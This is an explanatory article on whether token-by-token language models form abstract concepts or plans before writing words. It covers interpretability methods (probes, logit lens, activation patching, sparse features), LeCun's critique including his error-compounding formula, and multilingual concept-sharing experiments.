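# Whether language models that write one token at a time can form abstract concepts before the words

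## How a transformer produces text, and what forming a concept first would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. A transformer writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it cannot change a token it has already written.

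People often know roughly what they mean before they find the words. Researchers disagree about whether a transformer can do anything similar. Some critics argue that a system that only picks the next token cannot form an idea before the words, so its apparent concepts are just patterns among words. Other researchers have looked for such ideas inside models as they run. Much of the dispute depends on what the model computes at each step and what it keeps from one token to the next.

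### From a prompt to the next token

Suppose a model receives "The capital of Texas" and writes "is Austin". First, a program cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Common English words are usually single tokens, so this prompt probably makes four. Words in other languages often break into more pieces. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia"), which takes three tokens.

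The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, which it looks up in a table learned during training. It also adds information about the token's position in the sequence. Sizes vary by model. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, vectors of 5,376 numbers and 62 layers (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*). At this stage the vector for "Texas" holds little beyond the identity of the word, and nothing in it depends on "capital" yet.

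The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector without overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no computing itself. Every layer reads from the stream, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

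A layer has two main parts. One is a feedforward network (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions. In the account that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of the textbook, an attention head computes three smaller vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "Texas", the head compares the query there with the key at every position up to and including "Texas". The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the vectors' length:

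score = (query · key) / √d

The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. A high score for "capital" would bring information about capitals into the stream at "Texas", and later layers could combine the two into something that stands for Austin. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and they can use information only from the current position and earlier ones.

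After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned table, the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One run through the layers, ending in these probabilities, is called a forward pass.

The program that runs the model then chooses a token, often by a weighted random draw. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the Texas example, the first pass yields "is" and the second yields "Austin". Text generation in which each output becomes part of the next input is called autoregressive.

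Elhage and colleagues describe a "zero-layer" transformer, which goes straight from the token's vector to the unembedding. It can learn only which tokens tend to follow a given token, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". After "is", it would produce whatever usually follows "is", whether or not "Texas" came earlier. To produce "Austin", a transformer has to move information from the position of "Texas" to the position of "is".

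### What the model keeps between tokens

Two things carry over from one forward pass to the next. The first is the chosen token, which carries at most about 18 bits of information because it is a single choice from 262,208 possibilities. The probabilities behind the choice do not carry over. Once the model has drawn "all", the next pass receives no record that "the" was a close second, though it could in principle work that out again from the text.

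The model also has a cached state, made up of the keys and values it has computed at each layer and position. Later positions need these for attention, and *Full transformer block*, an online tutorial, explains that the program stores them in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them at every step. The stored values remain valid because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vectors at "Texas" depend only on "The capital of Texas", so they stay the same however the sentence continues.

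The cache can therefore store results that the model has computed from the text but not written down. If the layers at "Texas" have already computed something that stands for Austin, the keys and values there can hold it while the model writes "is", and attention can then fetch it for the next prediction. Everything in the cache follows from the text so far and the model's fixed parameters, so a model that discarded the cache and started again would compute the same values, apart from rounding.

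A later position can use such a conclusion only in layers above the one where it formed, because attention at each layer reads what the previous layer produced at earlier positions. If the Austin representation first appears at layer 40 of the "Texas" position, layer 41 at the next position can read it, but layer 10 cannot. An idea that takes most of the network's depth to form therefore leaves later positions few layers in which to work with it. The model can get the idea back at the bottom layer only by writing it out as a token.

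Experiments confirm that information carried by this route affects later words. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and altered the internal state at a single token. When that token was the line's last word, the models tended to end the next line on a different rhyme. The model's next-token prediction at that word plays no part, because the prompt already supplies the line break that follows. The change can therefore have reached the later words only through attention to the altered position. This shows that a transformer has somewhere to keep an idea before writing it, but further experiments are needed to establish whether models keep anything there that deserves to be called a concept.

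### Three questions that are easy to run together

Here, a "concept" is an internal representation that stands for the same thing across different wordings and tasks, and that the model can use. A concept of Austin would be active for "the capital of Texas" in English or Spanish, and would help the model answer questions about the city's population as well as its name. A state that only raises the probability of the word "Austin" would not qualify.

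The claim that a model "forms a concept before the words" can mean at least three different things: that the model holds the concept apart from any particular wording, that it holds the concept before writing the word for it, or that the concept shapes the earlier words so that the sentence leads up to that word.

Abstraction and foresight can occur separately. A model that reads "Austin" in a prompt and forms a language-neutral representation of the city has an abstract concept, but it has shown no foresight, because the word was already there. A model might also settle on a rhyme in "-ight" a whole line ahead, which would be foresight, but the representation would be of a sound, which is closely tied to wording. Evidence from rhymes therefore bears mainly on when a model forms a representation, and evidence from translation mainly on how abstract it is. In either case, the model might not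 use the representation to choose the intervening words.

For the claims about timing and influence there is a stricter definition to work with. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model engages in latent planning when it has an internal representation of a future token or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that token or concept later on. Formally, given an input of n tokens, the planned item appears at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. The very next token does not count.
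- **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context in which the planned item fits.

The paper's own example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have a representation of Austin at the position of "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition. But the Austin representation probably does nothing to produce "is". A model can predict "is" without representing which city is the capital, since "is" would fit just as well before "Houston". The backward condition fails, so on this definition the model has only looked up a fact early and kept it until needed, which does not count as planning.

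The case would be different if the word in between had to agree with the word after it, as "an" must agree with "accountant". A model that writes "an" *because* it has already selected "accountant" meets both conditions, even though it has planned only one word beyond the one it is writing.

If a model holds an unspoken answer for even one token, that seems enough to refute the claim that ideas cannot precede words. The backward condition is stricter because Hanna and Ameisen use "planning" to mean reasoning about the steps that lead to a goal, and a model can hold a word in advance without any such reasoning. Maar and colleagues also separate forward from backward planning, but their initial requirement is weaker. They define forward planning as creating an earlier representation that encodes properties of a later word, and they consider causation only when they ask whether the planning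 is "successful". The same model can therefore count as planning in one paper and not in the other, so it matters which condition an experiment has tested.

### Tools for reading a model's state

The vectors inside a model are lists of numbers. The simplest tool for finding out what they stand for is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the vector at a chosen layer and position. Ma and Rui's probes, for example, compute softmax(Wh + b), where h is the model's vector and W and b are numbers learned in training. Ma and Rui trained one set of probes on 1,000 rhyming couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the vector at the break between the lines.

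On ordinary text, probes got steadily worse the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break did far better. So information about the coming rhyme is present at the line break, and information about words that far ahead is not present everywhere in all text.

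The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to the vector at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a list of the tokens that the vector favours. The technique comes from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. It assumes that all layers encode meaning in the same way. This assumption often fails in early layers, and the list is then gibberish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a refinement, the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the changes between layers.

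Both methods look for something the researcher can already name. Sparse features offer a way to search more openly. A single number inside a feedforward network usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the first. Given the feedforward network's input h, it computes

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

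and then predicts the feedforward network's output as W₂z + b₂. The list z is very long, 163,840 entries per layer in the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used, and training pushes almost all of the entries to zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature. To label one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose scores it raises, and they might conclude that it stands for accounting.

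Researchers can also link features into a circuit, a diagram of which features activate which others on the way to an output. The method is limited because the labels are human judgements and the transcoder copies the original network imperfectly. Hanna and Ameisen hold the attention weights fixed when they draw circuits, so they miss any effect that a feature has by changing which positions a head attends to. Training transcoders for a large model takes a lot of compute, which is one reason Ma and Rui did not use them.

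### Why readable information may go unused

All of these tools can show that information is present, but when used only for reading, they can't show that the model does anything with it. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 4, its internal state must somehow encode the 4, and a probe could learn to predict from this that 10 will come three steps later. But the model only needs to add two each time, so the probe could predict 10 even if nothing inside the model represents 10 at that point.

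Information can also be present as a by-product. In the couplets, the position of the line break attends to the rhyming word just before it, and in doing so may copy some information about its sound. A probe will detect any such copy, whether or not a later computation uses it.

To find out, researchers have to change the state and see what happens to the output. One method, called steering, adds a vector to the model's activations during a run. Maar and colleagues average the activations over many lines that end in one rhyme, do the same for a second rhyme, and subtract the first average from the second. They multiply the resulting vector by 1.5 and add it at one token. If the model's next line now ends on the second rhyme, the vector has a causal effect. Researchers can test a feature in a similar way by setting it to zero or to several times its original value.

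Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal states with a state from another run. Ma and Rui ran a model on a line ending "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line with "fear" in place of "fright". They then repeated the "fright" run, but replaced the vector at one position with its counterpart from the "fear" run. In one trial, the model continued with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", even though the prompt still said "fright". As controls, they patched in a vector of zeros or one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These almost never produced a rhyme with "fear", so the effect came from the contents of the patch rather than from the disruption of patching.

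Using probes, Ma and Rui found rhyme information at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families they tested. But patching every layer at that position switched the rhyme in 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B and in only 1% in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B. In the latter two models, patching at the rhyming word itself switched the rhyme about three times in four, so the rhyme information they used came from that word instead of the line break.

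Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap with story characters. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A probe reading the state at the end of the prompt could often predict which animal would appear. With Llama-3-8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced that state, at all layers, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the second animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the original animal still appeared. Later tokens could attend to the replaced state, but it evidently did not determine which animal they named.

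Interventions can also be inconclusive. If a patch fails at one position, the information there was not decisive, but the model may still keep it elsewhere or in several places at once, as the rhyming word in Qwen and Llama illustrates. A successful patch shows that the model can respond to the inserted state, but Ma and Rui acknowledge that a representation might influence the output only when it is inserted artificially, and that their own experiments do not rule this out. Deleting a representation from an otherwise normal run, and finding that the behaviour disappears, is better evidence that the model was relying on it.

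## The argument that writing one token at a time rules out abstract concepts

The best-known critic of token-by-token generation is Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which by April 2026 had raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models (Brown University, 2026). His argument starts by contrasting language models with people, so it depends on both how people speak and what a transformer can do before it writes a word.

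### LeCun's case

LeCun gave the fullest version of this argument in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that a bilingual person thinks about a mathematical idea in much the same way whether they will answer in French or in English, and that imagining a water bottle rotated by 90 degrees requires no language at all. In his view, people do most of their thinking at this more abstract level and plan an answer there before putting it into words. He argued that a language model lacks this stage and produces one word after another, much as a distracted person answers an easy question without stopping to think.

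He also argued that because a model runs the same number of layers for every token, the computation it uses for an answer depends on the answer's length, not on the question's difficulty. In an interview for Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he contrasted this with reasoning, which takes as many steps as the problem requires and involves searching among possible answers.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun credited the style of training used for language models with producing systems that understand language and can translate between hundreds of languages. But he thinks language models lack a step in which they work out an answer in abstract terms before putting it into words. Critics who conclude that a model's concepts are only patterns among words go further than he does.

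LeCun's position has changed little over the years. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asked how machines could learn to represent plans at several levels of abstraction. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides from a talk at MIT, he wrote that language models "can't plan their answer" and called them "doomed" (LeCun, 2023). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that an intelligent system finds an answer by searching for it, and that it should search in an abstract space of representations, as he believes people do. Some systems now generate many answers and pick the best, but he regards this as a very primitive kind of search.

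He makes an exception for code and mathematics. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models do well in those fields because manipulating symbols there is itself a form of reasoning. But in September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026).

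### How far people plan before they speak

Research on speech partly supports LeCun's premise about people. In the model that the psycholinguist Willem Levelt set out in *Speaking* (1989), a speaker first forms a "preverbal message" that represents what they want to convey. A second process finds words and grammar for it, and a third produces the sounds.

Levelt's message still depends partly on language, because it has to include whatever the speaker's language requires people to express. A Spanish speaker who refers to a place chooses among three degrees of distance (*aquí*, *ahí* and *allí*), while an English speaker usually needs only "here" and "there". A speaker can also begin wording one part of a message while still working out the next.

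In *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (2002), Ferreira and Swets tested how much of an answer people prepare before they speak. They asked people to solve addition problems and give the result in sentences such as "The answer is fifty-eight". Without time pressure, harder sums made people start later but did not make the sentence take longer to say, which suggests that they finished the sum before speaking rather than while saying "The answer is". Under a deadline, harder sums both delayed the start and made the sentence take longer, so speakers were doing some of the arithmetic as they talked.

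People can therefore decide on an answer before choosing the words, but how much they decide beforehand depends on the circumstances. LeCun acknowledged some of this in the podcast, saying that thinking up puns is tied to a particular language and that people answer easy questions automatically. His argument depends only on people being able to plan this way, not on their always doing so, and on language models being unable to.

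### Planning failures in GPT-4

Early evidence for that claim came from Microsoft researchers. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues reported many impressive results from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, but also examples in which the model seemed unable to look ahead.

In one test, GPT-4 had to write a short poem whose last sentence used the words of the first in reverse order. It opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". A writer who was looking ahead would have chosen an opening that still made sense backwards. In another test, GPT-4 had to change one number on the left of the equation 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 so that the total became 99. It got this wrong. The solution is to replace the 4 with a 7, which the model has to find before it starts to write the new equation.

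In a third test, the team asked GPT-4 for the value of expressions like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with all four numbers between 0 and 9. It was right only 58% of the time when it answered directly, but every time when it wrote out the intermediate steps, even with numbers up to 40. The model could do each step, but it could not reliably do all of them before writing the first digit of the answer.

LeCun's description fits how GPT-4 failed on these tasks. But the failures don't show that autoregressive generation caused them, since a network with more layers or different training might have found the 7 in time. They also don't show that GPT-4 lacked concepts. It could have had a concept of multiplication but been unable to apply it twice and add the results within one forward pass. Most people would also need a draft or two to write the reversible poem, and GPT-4 couldn't revise its first attempt.

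### The error formula

LeCun's slides also contain a short mathematical argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose that e is 0.01. An answer of 200 tokens is correct with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same decay as a half-life. The chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate is 1%, and about every 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reports that he presented the formula again at New York University in September 2025.

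The algebra is correct, but it describes a real model only if e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and no later token can repair an earlier mistake. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the podcast, and he states the assumption explicitly on his 2025 slide.

In practice, errors are not independent, but this does not always help the models. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online essay that defends language models, quotes a supporter of LeCun who explains how one error can lead to the next. For example, a model analysing a chess game writes that a player has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model must then continue a text unlike those it learned from, and it continues as if the mistake were true. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls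 this problem by its standard name, exposure bias.

Measurements on repetitive tasks, in which every step has one right answer, fit that account. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences, then collapsed around a certain length, faster than LeCun's formula would predict, because earlier steps were making later errors more likely. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. Small errors from different parts of the context combine in the model's internal vector, and the model picks a wrong token when the total error exceeds a threshold. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, but when the context keeps repeating the same few items, the errors tend to point the same way and add up much faster.

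The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* builds it into a formal proof by defining the distance between the model's text and the correct text so that adding tokens can never reduce it. A transformer can't erase a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and then give the right one. The resulting text fails if every token has to be right, but it may succeed if only the final answer counts. A commenter replying to LeCun in the discussion below the essay argues that when a model reasons in writing, its chance of ending on the right answer can fall and then rise again.

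Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a two-state model in which text can go off track and get back on. Suppose again that each token has a 1% chance of taking the text off track, but that once it is off track, each token has a 10% chance of bringing it back. The chance that the text is on track then levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, by 200 tokens. LeCun's formula gives 13% at that length. Miranda suggests testing which curve fits better when a program checks the model's work, but reports no results.

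The error rate can also vary between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens that the rest of the text depends on. If only 20 of the 200 tokens have a 1% risk of error and the others have almost none, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The chance then falls more slowly as texts get longer, but it still falls, because longer texts usually contain more key tokens.

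Long outputs from current models challenge the formula. Code is a demanding test because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. To have an even chance of writing a 10,000-token program without an error, a model would need an e of about 0.00007, or one error in 14,000 tokens. Models in 2026 produce working programs of that length. Either their error rate on code is extremely low or they correct many of their errors along the way, and either way the problem is more fixable than LeCun's slide suggests. But coding systems also run their programs and feed the error messages back to the model, so their success is only partial evidence of what a model can write without help.

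LeCun's supporter gives a version of the argument that does not depend on errors being permanent. If a model's next-token probabilities differ even slightly from those of human writers, the mismatch accumulates. Over n tokens, the likelihood that a human would have written the model's text shrinks, relative to that of a typical human text, by a factor of about exp(−nτ), where τ measures the mismatch per token. The essay's author replies that the same is true of any two sources that differ a little. A long letter by one person is extremely unlikely to have come word for word from another, but it can still make perfect sense.

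LeCun's formula is about reliability, so even if his numbers were right, we could not use them to tell whether a model had an idea before it wrote the words. It would exactly describe a person who has a clear idea but misspeaks once in every hundred words. A program that copied out an encyclopedia without error would avoid the decline in accuracy that the formula predicts, without having any concepts.

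### Whether a model has anywhere to keep a plan

A more direct objection is that a transformer has no place to store an idea between tokens. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a later version of his slides, LeCun (2024) added "no memory" to his list of what language models lack. The *Contra LeCun* essay explains the point more fully, although it goes on to defend the models. It describes a model as a fixed function from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token, with no hidden "mind state" that has slots for things like John or the banana. On this account, any concepts that arise during the computation disappear when the step ends.

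A model could form a concept during a single forward pass even if it couldn't retain it afterward. But the cached state does keep intermediate results that later positions can use. In the couplet experiments by Maar and colleagues, altering the state at the end of one line changed the rhyme at the end of the next.

If the first half of a story leads a model to represent a particular ending, the model can use that representation when it writes later tokens, whether the program stores it in the cache or recomputes it each time. A defender of the objection could reply that the cache adds nothing to what the text already determines, but that would do little to strengthen the objection. The model can't, however, make a random choice without showing it in the text, because the only random draw picks the next token.

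### What the chain rule allows

There is also a general reason why writing one token at a time does not rule out planning. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text equals a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) gives the standard definition of an autoregressive model as an equation in which the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. This equation holds for every source of text, including a novelist who decides on the murderer before writing page one. A perfect next-token predictor trained on such novels would place clues as often as the novelists do. People also speak one word at a time, and we don't take this as evidence that they have no ideas.

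The equation does not show that a predictor works in the same way as the writer it imitates. Imagine a speaker who silently picks "owl" or "cat" at random, with equal chances, and then says "an owl" or "a cat". A perfect predictor gives "an" and "a" a probability of one half each. Once "an" is there, it gives "owl" a probability of 1:

P("an owl") = P("an") × P("owl" | "an") = ½ × 1 = ½

The speaker chose the animal first, and that determined the article. The predictor may work in the reverse order, drawing the article at random and then producing an animal that fits it. Because the predictor's output matches the speaker's exactly, no amount of text from the two would show this difference.

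An ordinary transformer given the same prompt is in the same state before the article on every run, so it can't represent "owl" as the choice on half of the runs and "cat" on the other half. It may represent both as candidates, or it may represent only that "a" and "an" are equally common here. If the prompt had asked for a bird that hoots at night, the model could have represented "owl" as the choice before writing "an", and researchers could look for that representation inside it.

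Another limitation of the chain rule supports LeCun's argument. The rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but a network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to compute them. Suppose a model has to answer a hard mathematical question with "yes" or "no" and then give the proof. To get the first word right, it might need to work out most of the proof in a single pass. LeCun mentioned the chain-rule factorisation in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview and said it is not obvious why training on it works at all. Researchers have used a puzzle about paths through a graph to study the separate question of whether such training teaches a model to look ahead.

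A model can get around the limit on computation by writing its reasoning before its answer, since every extra token brings another forward pass. LeCun told Gamble that this is a very inefficient way to make such systems approach reasoning. He may be right, but a model that works this way can reach an answer before it starts to word the reply, even if some of its reasoning is in words.

Neither the output format nor the training goal rules out abstract concepts or guarantees them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The analogy can't show that a model has concepts, but it explains why the training goal is a poor guide to what happens inside the model. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois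 (2026) also objects to LeCun's sharp division between systems that predict tokens and systems that model the world, and treats language models as a very restricted case of systems that model the world.

Astral Codex Ten also describes how Anthropic researchers studied the mechanism Claude uses to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. They found that the model tracks the number of characters in the current line. It represents this count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line width by rotating such curves. The count appears nowhere in the text. It is much narrower than LeCun's example of a mathematical idea that is the same in French and English, but the model has to work it out before it can predict whether the next token is a line break.

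## One concept expressed in several languages

LeCun gives the example of a person who thinks about a mathematical idea in the same way whether they answer in French or English. Researchers can test for something similar in a model by asking it the same question in several languages and checking whether the same internal representations lead to each answer. French and Chinese prompts have almost no tokens in common, so any processing they share is unlikely to depend on particular words.

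### The opposite of "small"

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to be the answer. The researchers then traced which features inside the model led to the answer.

The same features for smallness became active at the word "small", *petit* or 小. At the end of each prompt, other shared features represented the request for an opposite, and the two groups together activated features for largeness. A separate group represented the prompt's language, and features specific to that language then helped produce the right word for largeness. The shared groups contained 27 features, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit diagram for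 every prompt, so the three computations overlap a lot but are not identical.

The researchers then replaced each part in turn. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features that identify the language made the model answer in a different language.

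These swaps are better evidence than the overlap alone, because they show that a representation found in English can do the same job in French and Chinese. For the synonym swap, however, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their natural strength, and the answer changed only when they were above about four times that natural strength, so the features they found are probably only part of what the model uses. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if the model uses the same mechanism for each.

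One adjective could be a special case, so the researchers also gave the model paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations that Claude had written. For each pair of languages, they calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

If two versions of a paragraph in different languages each activate 1,000 features and share 500, the overlap is 500/1,500, or one third. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers shared many more features across languages. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The increase was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages, where similar spelling can't explain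 it. However, a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general trend with size.

Language is less of a single, separable part than the swaps suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have one representation of a passage's language for answering questions about it and another for continuing to write in it. In a later experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The results were similar across eight passages.

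The antonym experiment shows that a model can represent a meaning separately from the word it will write, because researchers could change either one and keep the other. This separation is the kind of abstraction LeCun described, though for a simple adjective. The experiment is not evidence of latent planning, because the answer is the next token and the concept of largeness comes before it only by forming in an earlier layer of the same forward pass.

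### Moving a concept between prompts

In an earlier study, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined Llama-2, an open model from Meta trained mostly on English text. They asked whether it handles other languages by translating the prompt into English internally, working out the answer in English and translating it back. Using the logit lens, they found that the middle layers often favoured the English word for an answer, and that only later layers favoured the word in the intended language.

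That finding came from reading the model's state. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) changed the state instead. In one of their tests, they took prompts in several languages that all called for the same concept and recorded the model's state at the last token of each. They averaged these states:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

They then inserted the average into a new prompt, in place of the state for a different concept, and had the model write a definition. If each language had its own unrelated code for a concept, the average would be meaningless. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) summarises their patching experiments as showing that language and concept can be changed independently.

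In one example of the method, from *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026), a model has to translate *seelik*, the Estonian word for "skirt", into French. The researchers replace the model's state at that word with the average of its states from two prompts about mills, one translating from Spanish to English and the other from Polish to Russian. The model then writes *moulin*, the French word for "mill". Neither mill prompt contained any French, so the concept came from the inserted state and the language from the original prompt.

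Körner and colleagues applied this test to 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model for mainly European languages. In their main test, they took the concept from prompts that did not use English or either language of the prompt that received it. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept in the right language at least as accurately as it translated the same concept normally. This was already true early in training, although the results depended on how much text in each language the model had seen.

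When the researchers checked answers by hand, they found that some of the apparent improvements were not better translation. Sometimes the patch led the model to pick a different sense of an ambiguous word. In other cases it made the model translate a word that it would otherwise have copied because the same spelling exists in both languages, as with French *coin* ("corner"). These cases make the accuracy figures harder to interpret, but they don't explain how a state from Spanish and Polish prompts can make a model write the French for "mill".

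Nouns may also be an easy case. Brinkmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. But *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that the features Brinkmann's team linked to negative polarity were barely shared across languages, and that the team did not test whether those features affected the output. So the evidence for shared concepts is stronger for things like mills than for the meaning of "not".

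### Is the shared concept really English?

A model that answers 大 could represent largeness in a form independent of any language, or mainly in the form it uses for the English word "big". In both cases, the representation is distinct from the word the model writes. But the second case is more compatible with the view that models only ever work with words, even if they don't always write those words.

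In a 2026 version of the antonym experiment, the model seems to favour English. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). They read its state with the Jacobian lens, which lists the tokens a state tends to make the model say, now or later. In the middle layers, the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" appeared alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

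In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens and found a similar pattern in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry most of a sentence's meaning, the models' states were close to English before moving to the target language. Steering also worked better with vectors computed from English text, even when the prompt and answer were in another language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness were linked more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which relied more on language-specific features.

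Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave reasons for caution in July 2026. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he pointed out that English tokens might rank highly for statistical reasons. A token's score depends on both the direction and the length of its output vector:

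score = |h| × |e| × cos θ

Here h is the model's state, e is the token's vector and θ is the angle between them. Suppose a state points equally towards "big" and 大, but the vector for "big" is 10% longer. The score for "big" will then be 10% higher, so it will come first in the list even though the state's direction is no closer to English than to Chinese.

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It reports that tokens from languages with a lot of training data tend to have longer vectors, which sometimes makes models switch into the wrong language. But it reports long vectors for both English and Chinese, so if the same is true of Claude, vector length would not explain why "big" appears so prominently when the answer is Chinese.

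Vector length alone can't explain why the swap changed the answer either, but Nanda also expected the vectors for a word and its translation to be similar, differing mostly by a component for the language. This matters for the swap. Suppose that the vector for "big" is the sum of a size component and an English component, and that the vector for "long" is the sum of a length component and the same English component. Swapping the two words changes the state by a multiple of

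(length + English) − (size + English) = length − size

In this simplified picture, the English component cancels out, so the researchers replaced one meaning with another without changing the language. That is why the answer could still come out in Chinese. The experiment is good evidence that the meaning affects the answer. But it would work equally well whether the concept was language-neutral or tied to English, so it is poor evidence for either possibility.

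Nanda and two collaborators replicated the multilingual results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open model, both when reading the intermediate concept and when swapping it. He thought the overall evidence suggested that Claude represents things in English by default, but he suspected that Chinese models use a mixture of English and Chinese.

The method used to identify the language of a model's internal state can also change the result. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two other methods. The tuned lens adds a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final state. The third method doesn't use the vocabulary, but learns where a model's states tend to lie for text in each language and then checks which group a new state most resembles.

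The logit lens found much more English than the third method did when both were applied to the same states. The gap was especially large in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Bayazit and colleagues could not say which method was right, because nobody can directly observe which language a model is using internally. They also did not test whether changing the states would affect the output.

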